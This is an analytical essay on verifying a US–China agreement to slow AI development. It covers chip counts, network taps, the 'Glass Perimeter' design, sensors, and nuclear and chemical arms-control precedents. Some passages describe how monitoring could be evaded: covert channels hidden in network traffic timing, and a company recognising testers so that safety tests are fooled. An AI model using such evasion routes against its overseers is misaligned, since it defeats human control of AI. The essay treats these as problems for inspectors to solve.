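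The article aims to make a slowdown enforceable. It acknowledges that devices for checking chips without revealing secrets are not yet secure enough to withstand a determined government, which might extract their keys or fake the work that chips appear to be doing. But it argues that inspections need not wait for better devices. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for a forbidden training run or for AI systems doing research on their own.

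The article argues that exposing secrets through inspections would do little harm because the secrets are already leaking. Employees move between companies, publish research and announce breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, hack networks and tamper with hardware before it arrives. If one country raced ahead, its rival would therefore soon catch up on algorithms.

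There is good reason to think security is poor. Perrigo's account of American datacenters supports this, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) warns that China might get ahead partly through espionage. Outsiders may not hear about the worst leaks. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it believed the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

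But leaking some secrets is very different from handing over all of them. Harack and colleagues don't expect spying to give two powers reliable knowledge of each other's AI work. A spy who copies a folder may not know whether the method in it is current or whether it worked. An inspector who can read the logs and question the researchers would know both. The inspector would also learn which ideas had failed, and this could save a rival a great deal of compute. Anthropic clearly thinks it still has secrets to protect, since it removed most of METR's best evidence from a public report.

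The article compares whole-lab inspection to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases. But reading an AI company's work logs might well teach a rival how to build a better model, whereas counting warheads doesn't teach anyone how to build a better warhead. The argument also depends on security staying bad. If American companies learned to keep Chinese spies out, letting in Chinese inspectors would give away much more. Marsh writes that bad security is "kind of like transparency", so improving it might also make a secret burst of AI progress more likely.

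Inspecting whole labs makes more sense as part of a slowdown than as a first step. Without agreed limits, a lab could freely use what it learned about a rival's methods, as it could under total research transparency. Inspectors also wouldn't need access to the whole lab to count chips.

A weaker version could still be useful early on. The article expects that a government could introduce whole-lab inspection quickly at home. The US and China could each inspect their own companies and exchange only their conclusions, while foreign inspectors only counted chips. Each government would have to take the other's conclusions largely on trust, but the officials writing the progress reports would have seen the evidence themselves.

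## What would later limits on AI need that a first agreement could supply?

If the two governments later wanted to limit AI, inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and Horinger's chips could perform that many in about four hours. Counting chips would not reveal such a run, because the same chips would be in the same racks before and after it.

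### What each limit would require

A cap on training compute is the easiest limit to write down. To enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference and add up the operations in each run, including runs split between several sites.

A ban on certain research would stop developers from getting around the cap with better algorithms. One such advance, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of seven. But researchers can think of a better algorithm without using many chips, so inspectors would mostly have to learn about it from people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total.

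If governments required safety tests before release, inspectors would have to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it runs. Trying out the public product isn't enough because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a dishonest company might recognize the testers and fool them, and such tests miss models the company uses only internally.

An inference-only rule would let datacenters run approved models but not train new ones. It would preserve much of the industry's revenue but wouldn't make the approved models harmless. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as research that brings superintelligence closer.

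Baker and colleagues reduce verification to four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether anyone has a large number of undeclared chips. A verification system is only about as good as its weakest answer, because a cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were worst at answering. Marsh's first step would mainly help answer the fourth question.

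The RAND researchers describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence gathering. Each could in principle answer all four questions, and using several would give inspectors a backup if one failed.

### Security features inside chips

Many AI chips already have security features that could help. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the models, data and code the chip used. With confidential computing, two parties can feed encrypted data into an agreed program without seeing each other's data. For example, China could run a secret safety test on a secret American model, and both sides would learn only whether the model had passed. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic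 and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

In theory, these features offer the most complete view of a chip's work. But the operator physically controls the chip, and the operator's government may have influence over the manufacturer. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Inspectors from either country would also have little reason to trust a record signed by the other country's chips, whether Huawei's or Nvidia's.

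### Network taps

A network tap is a separate device, so inspectors can use it without trusting the AI chips. It copies the traffic on a cable and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Changing a single character changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The inspecting side keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Months later, the inspecting side can ask for the data behind a particular hash and confirm that the operator hasn't altered it. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a datacenter.

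Taps are cheapest at the edge of the datacenter, where users' questions come in and answers go out. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a group of 256 H100s serving a chatbot sends out less than 1 gigabit per second, about a tenth of what one cheap network card can handle. Even if real traffic were 100 times higher, taps for a datacenter with 200,000 chips would cost about $885,000 in materials, or roughly 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1.

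Inside the datacenter, chips exchange far more data. Taps on the links to the storage system would show when chips load or save a model and would cost about 0.3 to 0.5 percent as much as the datacenter. Taps on the optical links between chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, depending on which links they covered, and could record only a random sample of the traffic. If these percentages held for Horinger, the storage taps would cost $19 million to $32 million and the taps between chips $13 million to $96 million.

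The main gap is the copper wiring that often connects chips in the same rack, which is much harder to tap than optical fiber. Tapping it would require help from the companies that make the network equipment, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. Nvidia already connects 72 chips with copper in one rack. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, so a company could complete a frontier training run inside one group without sending any data through a tap on the links between groups.

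An operator might also hide messages in the timing or labels of ordinary traffic. Taps at the edge could delay the traffic slightly and rewrite the labels, which Cankaya guesses would limit hidden messages to around 100 bits per second. Nobody has checked this figure against real traffic, and Cankaya calls it the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough. At 100 bits per second, smuggling out a model with a trillion 8-bit numbers would take about 2,500 years, but a 1,000-character instruction would take 80 seconds.

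Germany's stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to keep exact records of trading traffic. Unlike an exchange, which can choose a supplier it trusts, a Chinese datacenter would have to accept a device chosen by Americans.

### The Glass Perimeter

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines taps with a way to check what the recorded traffic means. The design also goes by the name Glass Perimeter, because the two sides' electronics never touch and exchange data only as light. For a datacenter that runs finished models, it would work roughly like this:

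1. Optical splitters copy everything that enters or leaves the datacenter. They contain no electronics, so both sides can easily inspect them.
2. A computer belonging to the inspecting side turns the copy into signed hashes and sends only these home. The operator computes the same hashes before passing the message on, so it knows that the message contains no secrets.
3. The operator keeps the original data and a list describing each item.
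4. The inspecting side picks some of the hashes, at random or because something on the list looks odd. The operator must then bring the matching data and the model into a sealed room at the datacenter.
5. In that room, computers belonging to each side repeat the calculation. They check that it gives the recorded answer and that the rules allow it. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the two countries need to trust only simple parts that both can inspect, such as the splitters, and not each other's chips.

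Inspectors can learn a lot by checking a small random sample of records. If a share p of the records break the rules, the chance that n random checks find no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 300 checks without a violation, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records broke the rules, however large the datacenter.

One percent of New Carlisle would still be about 6,900 H100-equivalents, but inspectors would be more likely to detect a forbidden run as they made more checks. At 40 percent of peak speed, the site performs about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations a day, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use about 2 percent of a day's computing. If the run also produced 2 percent of that day's records, the day's 300 checks would include about six of those records on average, with about a 0.2 percent chance of missing them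 all. Spreading the run over a month wouldn't help the operator, because inspectors would make 9,000 checks in that time.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that forbidden work produces a proportionate share of records, and that repeating a computation always exposes a false record. AI chips can also give slightly different answers when they repeat the same computation, which could make an accurate record look false.

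The design is better suited to inference than to training. A few chips can reproduce a chatbot's answer in seconds. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks and save their progress only occasionally, so repeating even the work between two saves might take much of the datacenter. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* nevertheless presents the system as a platform for many rules, such as a ban on training or a list of approved models.

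The Glass Perimeter is still a draft, but Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on the outline of a minimal system. The operator would declare its work, and the inspecting side would check the declarations using devices outside the chips and a secure computer cluster that can send out very little information.

### Sensors

Inspectors could also measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than the jobs need, and physical patterns that don't match the jobs. To check that a declared training run happened, inspectors would repeat random parts of it on computers that both sides had secured.

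These measurements are imprecise. If they were off by 5 percent, inspectors at New Carlisle could miss work equal to that of about 34,500 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in six weeks. A sensor on every chip would give better readings than one per rack, but covering all datacenter AI chips would then take millions of sensors. Sensors are therefore better suited to enforcing a high cap than a low one.

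### People

Employees may know things that no device would detect. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their company's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer who knew that a declared safety test never happened could then report it without seeking out an inspector.

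In interviews, staff may reveal a violation without meaning to, for example because their accounts don't match. The two governments could protect secrets by agreeing on the questions beforehand. Intelligence agencies don't need the host country's cooperation, but third countries would find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

These methods also make the hardware harder to defeat. A government that wanted to get around a network tap might need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the effort. But as AI does more of the research, fewer people may know what a lab is working on. This would weaken the checks on a research ban most, because they depend so heavily on people.

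### Restricting datacenters to inference

Marsh expects AI companies to lobby hard against any deal that makes them unplug their chips, because they would lose their main source of revenue. He therefore proposes the kit, which would restrict existing datacenters to inference on models from an approved list.

One way to allow inference but prevent training is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, according to Scher and colleagues, so chips joined by slow cables could do inference but not train large models. A system like the Glass Perimeter could also check that answers came from an approved model, and power readings can roughly indicate whether chips are training. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives reason to doubt that an inference-only rule would stop training by itself, since much modern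 training consists of inference.

Marsh wants the US government to fund development of a working package and test it at small American datacenters. New datacenters would then have to be ready for quick conversion, and a government agency would train a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. In July 2026 *Plan A*, a list of further work suggested by the AI Futures Project, reported that parts of this were in progress but more was needed.

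### What has been tested so far

Two companies are already working with real hardware, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

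| Method | What exists | Pilots by late 2026 | What remains to be built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Secure boot and confidential computing on some AI chips | Confidential safety tests in Britain | Features that a government with physical access can't defeat |
| Network taps | Commercial taps for stock exchanges | Amodo's rack | Taps for copper links, and tests against hidden messages |
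| Glass Perimeter | A draft design and many of the parts | Amodo's rack tests the basic idea | A complete system, and a practical version for training |
| Sensors | Ordinary power meters | Amodo is studying power analysis | Good estimates of the power each job should use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long-established methods in other fields | No joint US–China program | Agreed questions, and protection for staff |
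| Intelligence | National agencies | No trial needed | Ways to share findings without exposing sources |
| Inference-only package | Some of the parts | Parts in development | A working package and trained installers |

These pilots are tiny compared with Horinger's 112,000 chips, and because they use Nvidia chips, they reveal little about Huawei's. Funding has been small too. The largest grants Baker and colleagues mention for 2024 came to $4.1 million, and they found that most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no work in early 2025. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

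### What a first agreement could add

Harack and colleagues argue that near-term research and government policy can make later agreements easier to verify by reducing costs and security concerns. A first agreement could do some of this, but it would help with some limits more than others.

| Later limit | What a first agreement could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | The most operations the declared chips could perform | A reliable record of what they did |
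| Research ban | Experience with interviewing staff | A definition of banned research, and access to researchers |
| Safety tests before release | Shared test methods and results | Proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Inference-only operation | Building plans and a place to try the equipment | A package that works |

A baseline count of chips would help with every limit that depends on them. To look for undeclared work with power readings, inspectors first need to know how many chips are drawing the power and what kind they are. If a site had 10 percent more chips than it declared, the operator might use the extra ones for forbidden work while every declared chip appeared to be doing legal work.

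Building plans would help with network taps, which are of little use if even one cable bypasses them. Inspectors who check the plans for hidden rooms could also mark everywhere a data cable enters the building.

The agreement could also create places to test monitoring devices. Each government could set aside a few racks at one declared site, run dummy workloads on them and invite the other side to install its taps and sensors. The host government would then try to cheat without being detected. Such tests would be far more realistic than a company's own trials, because the people trying to defeat the devices would work for the government being monitored. But that government might save its best tricks for later use, so independent teams should also attack the devices, as Baker and colleagues recommend.

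Inspectors would gain experience counting racks, but checking a network tap is a different job. Baker and colleagues consider computer security the most useful background for developing verification technology. If each inspection team included a few security engineers from the start, the two countries would have people who understood both the verification devices and the datacenters when they needed to install the devices at scale.

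The rules for access would need more changes. A datacenter owner who accepts an inspector for a few days might still refuse a tap, which stays in place and copies everything that passes through it. A first agreement could at least settle simpler matters, such as who escorts foreign staff, how both sides examine a new device and when an operator may disconnect it.

A first agreement could also give governments practice in settling disputes while the stakes are low. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The same deadlines would work for a disagreement over 200 missing chips. Officials who were used to resolving such cases might be less likely to treat a failed sensor as proof of a secret training run.

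A first agreement could give engineers somewhere to test devices, but companies would still have to design and manufacture them, and the tests might show that some don't work. The agreement also wouldn't settle where to set a cap or which research to ban, and neither government would have promised to punish a violation. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a country that tries to build superintelligence. Accepting those terms would be a much larger step for the two governments than agreeing to count each other's chips.

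### MIRI's route to a full treaty

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages from today's situation to their treaty and beyond, as one possible path and not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the two leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, and their governments start research on verification. In the second, officials set up secure channels, give notice of major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports that cover their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of datacenters. In the third, they negotiate limits while testing ways to verify how chips are used. The full treaty takes effect in the fourth. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for putting the solutions into practice.

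Marsh's mutual inspections would fall between the second and third stages. By then, each country would have told the other where its datacenters are and how much capacity they have. Inspectors would confirm those reports before anyone relied on them to enforce a limit.

It would also make sense to test monitoring devices at this point, before serious negotiations over limits. If negotiators agreed on a cap of 10²⁴ operations and then found that inspectors could reliably detect only runs of 10²⁶ or more, they would have to reopen the deal or accept a rule that either side could break unnoticed. Test results would let them choose a cap that inspectors could enforce. But a separate testing stage takes time, which is a reason to begin the engineering work before any agreement.

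If the two governments wanted limits before the devices were ready, they could use a crude rule from the draft treaty, which requires operators to switch off their chips wherever inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. As Kokotajlo pointed out, inspectors could already verify a shutdown, and they would know from a first agreement which buildings to visit.

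## Have trial inspections and data exchanges led to arms limits before?

Marsh expects early inspections to lay the basis for verifying later limits. US and Soviet experience with nuclear, chemical and missile treaties gives this idea some support, but the two countries usually agreed on a limit first and sent inspectors afterwards.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not ratify it until 1990, though both said they were complying. *The Politics of Verification*, by van der Vink and Paine (1993), gives the fullest account of the delay. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site.

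The two governments argued over how to measure an explosion from abroad. In the 1970s American scientists could estimate a test's size from seismic waves to within a factor of two, so 95 percent of their readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. They also had to correct for geology, because hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore overstates the size of explosions in most other places, and it put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. For Soviet tests, American officials applied only about half the correction that the data suggested, and from 1981 to 1990 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

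Officials also told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured that low, and the same chance of being measured above 600. A government that hid AI chips would take a similar risk, because it couldn't know whether the other side's estimate would be too low or too high.

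The treaty provided for an exchange of data on past tests after ratification, which would have reduced the error. The exchange did not take place until June 1988, when the Soviet Union supplied the yields of five earlier tests. That summer the two countries also carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured one explosion at the other's test site. The United States hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yield, according to a 1988 White House statement (Reagan Library). Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The Americans shipped 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the test at the Soviet site, according to *JVE at Nevada Test Site* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

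In the first test, in Nevada on August 17, 1988, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured a legal 140. The test was probably legal, because CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30 percent and a reading of 163 was consistent with a true yield of 125. The two governments had also agreed in the 1970s to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. An AI agreement would need similar tolerances, since an estimate based on power or cooling could easily exceed an honest declaration.

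The second test followed in Kazakhstan in September. Negotiators then completed new verification rules that included on-site measurement, and the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making this possible. The center also reports that the leader of the Soviet technical team thought the experiment's main result was that he and his colleagues had got to know American nuclear physicists.

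The experiment therefore helped the two countries ratify a limit they had signed 14 years earlier, but it did much less to produce a new one. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials used CORRTEX to put off a complete test ban. The method requires a hole beside the bomb, so it can't detect secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because talks about such methods used up time that might have gone toward a ban.

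The US government had also turned down chances to collect better evidence. In 1979 it proposed a seismic station inside the Soviet Union, then decided not to supply the equipment. In the late 1980s the White House rejected a plan for 12 stations while complaining that seismologists lacked hard data. More stations would have let scientists combine estimates from several kinds of seismic wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√n), so three methods each accurate to within a factor of two give about 1.5. Investigators could combine estimates of a datacenter's size in the same way if the estimates' errors are independent.

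In 1996 governments concluded a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. A government that didn't want limits on AI could similarly use chip counts to delay them, by insisting on ever more trials at declared sites. The two countries could make this harder by setting a date in the first agreement for talks on limits.

### Trial visits to chemical weapons sites

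The closest precedent for Marsh's proposal is a memorandum on chemical weapons that the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed in Wyoming in September 1989. It provided for data exchanges and visits but set no limits, and was meant to help negotiators finish a global ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996) describes two phases. In the first, the countries exchanged general data and visited sites that the host chose. In the second, they exchanged detailed data and carried out inspections.

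The first phase ended by February 1991, more or less as planned. The Soviet Union declared 40,000 tons of chemical agents. But earlier American intelligence estimates and three Russian scientists contradicted this figure, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). American officials also believed that Russia was concealing a program to develop binary weapons, which combine two chemicals to make a poison.

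The second phase went badly. The detailed exchange was due in the spring of 1992 but happened two years late. The committee blamed the delay on Russian worries about cost, disputes over what to do with old weapons factories, and poor coordination in Moscow. It also suspected that Russia feared what inspectors might find. When the inspections began, Russia at first rejected American technical equipment and even safety gear.

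The United States helped weaken the trial too. The memorandum provided for 15 inspections. In March 1993 American officials decided to cut them to ten and drop all undeclared sites, and in November they cut them to five. They wanted to get the stalled trial moving, but they also doubted whether inspectors should have so much access. Government lawyers had warned that the United States couldn't guarantee entry to private facilities without a new law. The committee concluded that the remaining inspections would contribute little to verification, though they would give both sides useful practice.

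Negotiators completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, almost two years before the first trial challenge inspection in Russia, so they could have learned from the general data and the hosted visits but not from the inspections. The inspections were more useful for putting the convention into practice. They gave the American inspection agency experience for later work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding (Wyoming MOU)*, and the results helped the commission that was setting up the convention's inspectorate. The convention uses the same combination of declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections, with managed access to protect secrets.

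Marsh could also cite a hopeful result from June 1990, just over eight months after the Wyoming meeting, when the two countries signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and reduce their stockpiles to equal, low levels. The preamble cites the Wyoming memorandum, according to a text published by the Federation of American Scientists. But the agreement never entered into force.

The main warning for AI is that visits to sites the host has chosen are much easier to arrange than inspections that might catch cheating. The US and China should settle the number of inspections, the permitted equipment and the legal right to enter private buildings before signing a first agreement. Otherwise, each could blame the other for delays while both quietly cut the inspections they disliked.

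### Counting missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. It began with baseline inspections, in which each side checked the other's declaration at nearly every site. The table gives figures from an official history republished by the Federation of American Scientists.

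| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 31 | 130 |
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
| All declared items, including support equipment | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Baseline inspections by the other side | 31 | 114 |

Inspectors did all of this in 60 days, from July 1 to August 29, 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, teams of up to ten gave 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country and named the site only after they arrived. The hosts then had nine hours to take them there, and the inspection could last 24 hours. Both countries had rehearsed with mock inspections. Together the teams recorded 7,681 items, or about 99 percent of the declared total, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

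The governments had corrected many mistakes before the inspections began. Treaty documents published by the Federation of American Scientists show that in May 1988 the two sides changed map coordinates, numbers of missiles and launchers, and even the length of a missile stage. The Soviet Union replaced one site for destroying missiles with another more than 1,000 kilometers away. But neither side could use a correction to remove a building from the plans that inspectors would follow. The same rule would work for a chip register. Before the first visit, a government could freely correct its chip counts but couldn't remove a datacenter hall.

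Careful counting at declared sites did not reveal the most serious omission. Moscow declared 239 SS-23 missiles and destroyed them all under inspection, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. In March 1990 East Germany acknowledged having 24 more. The Soviet Union had transferred a total of 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria two years before signing the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The declaration had therefore left out 23 percent of the 311 missiles. A Los Angeles Times commentary complained that Washington had accepted an unprovable Soviet claim about when the transfers took place. If the claim was true, the transfers did not break the treaty.

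A low American estimate had made the omission harder to notice. A Pentagon report had put the Soviet stock at "over 75" SS-23s, so officials readily accepted a declaration of about 200, according to *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a critical speech by a Republican congressman. The same could happen with chips. If American officials believed China had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, they might welcome a declaration of 2 million as unusually honest even if the true figure was 2.8 million.

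In March 1990 Soviet officials refused to let Americans X-ray three missile containers at a monitored factory, and the US secretary of state protested personally, according to the Los Angeles Times. But inspections continued, and in July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

START's baseline inspections began in March 1995 and covered 71 facilities in four former Soviet states and 38 in the United States over four months. The head of the American inspection agency told Carey (1995) that the data exchange was the heart of the treaty, because each side learned what the other had actually built instead of what intelligence agencies had reported. After the baseline inspections, inspectors would check each new facility and confirm closures. A chip register would need similar follow-up checks, because even a perfect baseline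 would be of little use if nobody inspected datacenters built later.

### Limits without inspections, and inspections without limits

For decades the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that these objections held up arms control during the Cold War. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the early 1970s, each checked the other with satellites, seismographs and spies. Governments can sometimes choose a limit they can check without visits. For AI, they might agree not to build any new datacenter above a certain size, since satellites can watch construction sites. A cap on training compute would be much harder to check from outside.

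The 1992 Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for transparency without limits. It let its members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory but didn't restrict their weapons. The United States left in 2020, after accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left in 2021. Years of flights didn't stop relations from getting worse, and both countries gave up the flights once relations were bad enough. An AI agreement with inspections and no limits could end the same way.

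New START shows that limits can outlast inspections. Its inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026. The breakdown in relations ended the transparency despite decades of experience with inspections.

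### Did transparency cause the limits?

If trial inspections had caused the limits, they should have come first. The dates mostly show the reverse.

| Limit | Negotiators agreed on it | Inspections or joint measurements began |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban | 1974 | 1988 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | July 1988 |
| START I | July 1991 | March 1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | September 1992 | Hosted visits by early 1991, trial inspections in 1994 |

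The INF inspections began before START I was signed, and a Soviet inspection official said in August 1988 that the experience could help control strategic weapons. But START I took nine years to negotiate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*, so the talks began long before the inspections.

A political change in Moscow explains the timing better. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and that August stopped Soviet nuclear testing for 19 months, although the United States kept testing. He later accepted the inspections his predecessors had refused. According to a Soviet foreign ministry official quoted by van der Vink and Paine, Moscow went along with Washington on nuclear testing because it wanted agreements to reduce strategic weapons and conventional forces. So it accepted American measuring equipment partly because it already wanted limits on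 other arms.

Transparency still mattered. After the data exchange and the joint experiment, the US government softened its accusation that Soviet tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit, and the Senate approved a treaty it had twice failed to ratify. The United States also built up an inspection agency, which grew to 760 people in the early 1990s, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Without the INF inspections, the agency would have had far fewer experienced people when START and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

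Inspections may also have helped politically. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that inspections were oversold as a way to catch cheats, and that the INF Treaty relied on them because the public had come to equate verification with inspection. If so, inspections can make an arms limit easier to ratify even when satellites and spies do much of the monitoring.

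All these cases involve the same two rivals, and most of the progress came in a few unusual years, so we can't separate the effect of inspections from that of better relations. Most plausibly, transparency helps governments ratify and enforce limits they already want, but rarely makes them want limits. That is enough to support Marsh's first claim, which is only about verifying a deal that both sides come to want. But it gives little reason to expect that counting chips would persuade a reluctant president or general secretary to accept a cap.

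### How AI chips differ from missiles

Most missiles stood on military bases, so a government could order its officers to let inspectors in. But private companies own most of the large American AI datacenters, and the Wyoming trial shows how much trouble this can cause. Companies can also lobby against inspections, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it feared that inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would expose trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

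AI chips also do useful civilian work. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty without disrupting civilian businesses, but a datacenter may serve millions of customers. The same chips can work for a hospital and an army on the same day. Inspectors could identify a banned missile by measuring it, but they can't detect misuse of chips by counting them.

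The third difference is that AI computing capacity is growing quickly, whereas the INF Treaty banned new missiles, so the legal stock could only fall after the baseline. The computing capacity of the largest datacenter known to Epoch AI grew more than eightfold between August 2024 and March 2026. START's inspectors began work more than three and a half years after the signing, and a similar delay would leave an AI declaration far out of date.

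Growth also gives governments a reason to rush before a limit starts. The Threshold Test Ban took effect almost two years after it was signed, and the United States used that time to test new warheads at yields roughly two to seven times the coming limit. If Washington and Beijing expected a cap on training compute to follow their first agreement, each might train its largest models while inspectors were still counting chips.

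Two comparisons are more encouraging. The INF baseline inspections covered about 160 sites in 60 days, and on the most favorable estimate, about 190 sites hold nearly all of the world's AI compute. A ten-hour check of 60 racks would fit into a 24-hour visit. Chip production is also more concentrated than the nuclear trade. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each kind of equipment covered by the main nuclear export group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

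The same paper, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, draws on this history to propose trial datacenter audits under an international AI agency. Inspectors would visit only the largest sites and check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring features of randomly chosen chips or racks. But the paper puts these audits in the last of five phases, after governments have tested frontier models and agreed on safety standards, and it predicts that the agency will start without China. It notes that the IAEA's members did not agree on a model for inspections until 13 years after its founding.

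Marsh would start with inspections and include China from the beginning. That order makes more sense for a simple chip count, because counting racks doesn't require agreed safety standards or remote monitoring. The INF inspectors started work seven months after the signing because they had a clear list of objects to count and measure. Two governments could draw up a similar list for AI chips.

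## Does waiting make verification harder?

Marsh wants the US government to start planning immediately, partly because a list of AI chips goes out of date much faster than a list of missiles. Marsh points to the growing stock of chips and China's own chip industry. Other researchers worry that chips will spread to more owners, that developers will learn to train models across many small sites, that better algorithms will reduce the compute a dangerous project needs, and that monitoring equipment takes years to develop. The evidence from 2026 supports some of these arguments much better than others.

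### How fast the stock is growing

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock had tripled in that year. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth slightly lower, at 2.6 times in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the leading chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

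The number of physical chips is rising much more slowly. Nvidia sold 4.5 million in 2025 and should sell about 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of 31 percent. The work of counting chips therefore grows fairly slowly, but each chip that inspectors miss matters more, because the average 2026 chip provides as much compute as about 3.9 H100s.

This growth probably can't last. Annual spending on AI chips and datacenters is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep expanding their compute this quickly unless AI transforms the economy. If growth slows, a year of delay now will set verification back proportionally more than a year of delay in the 2030s.

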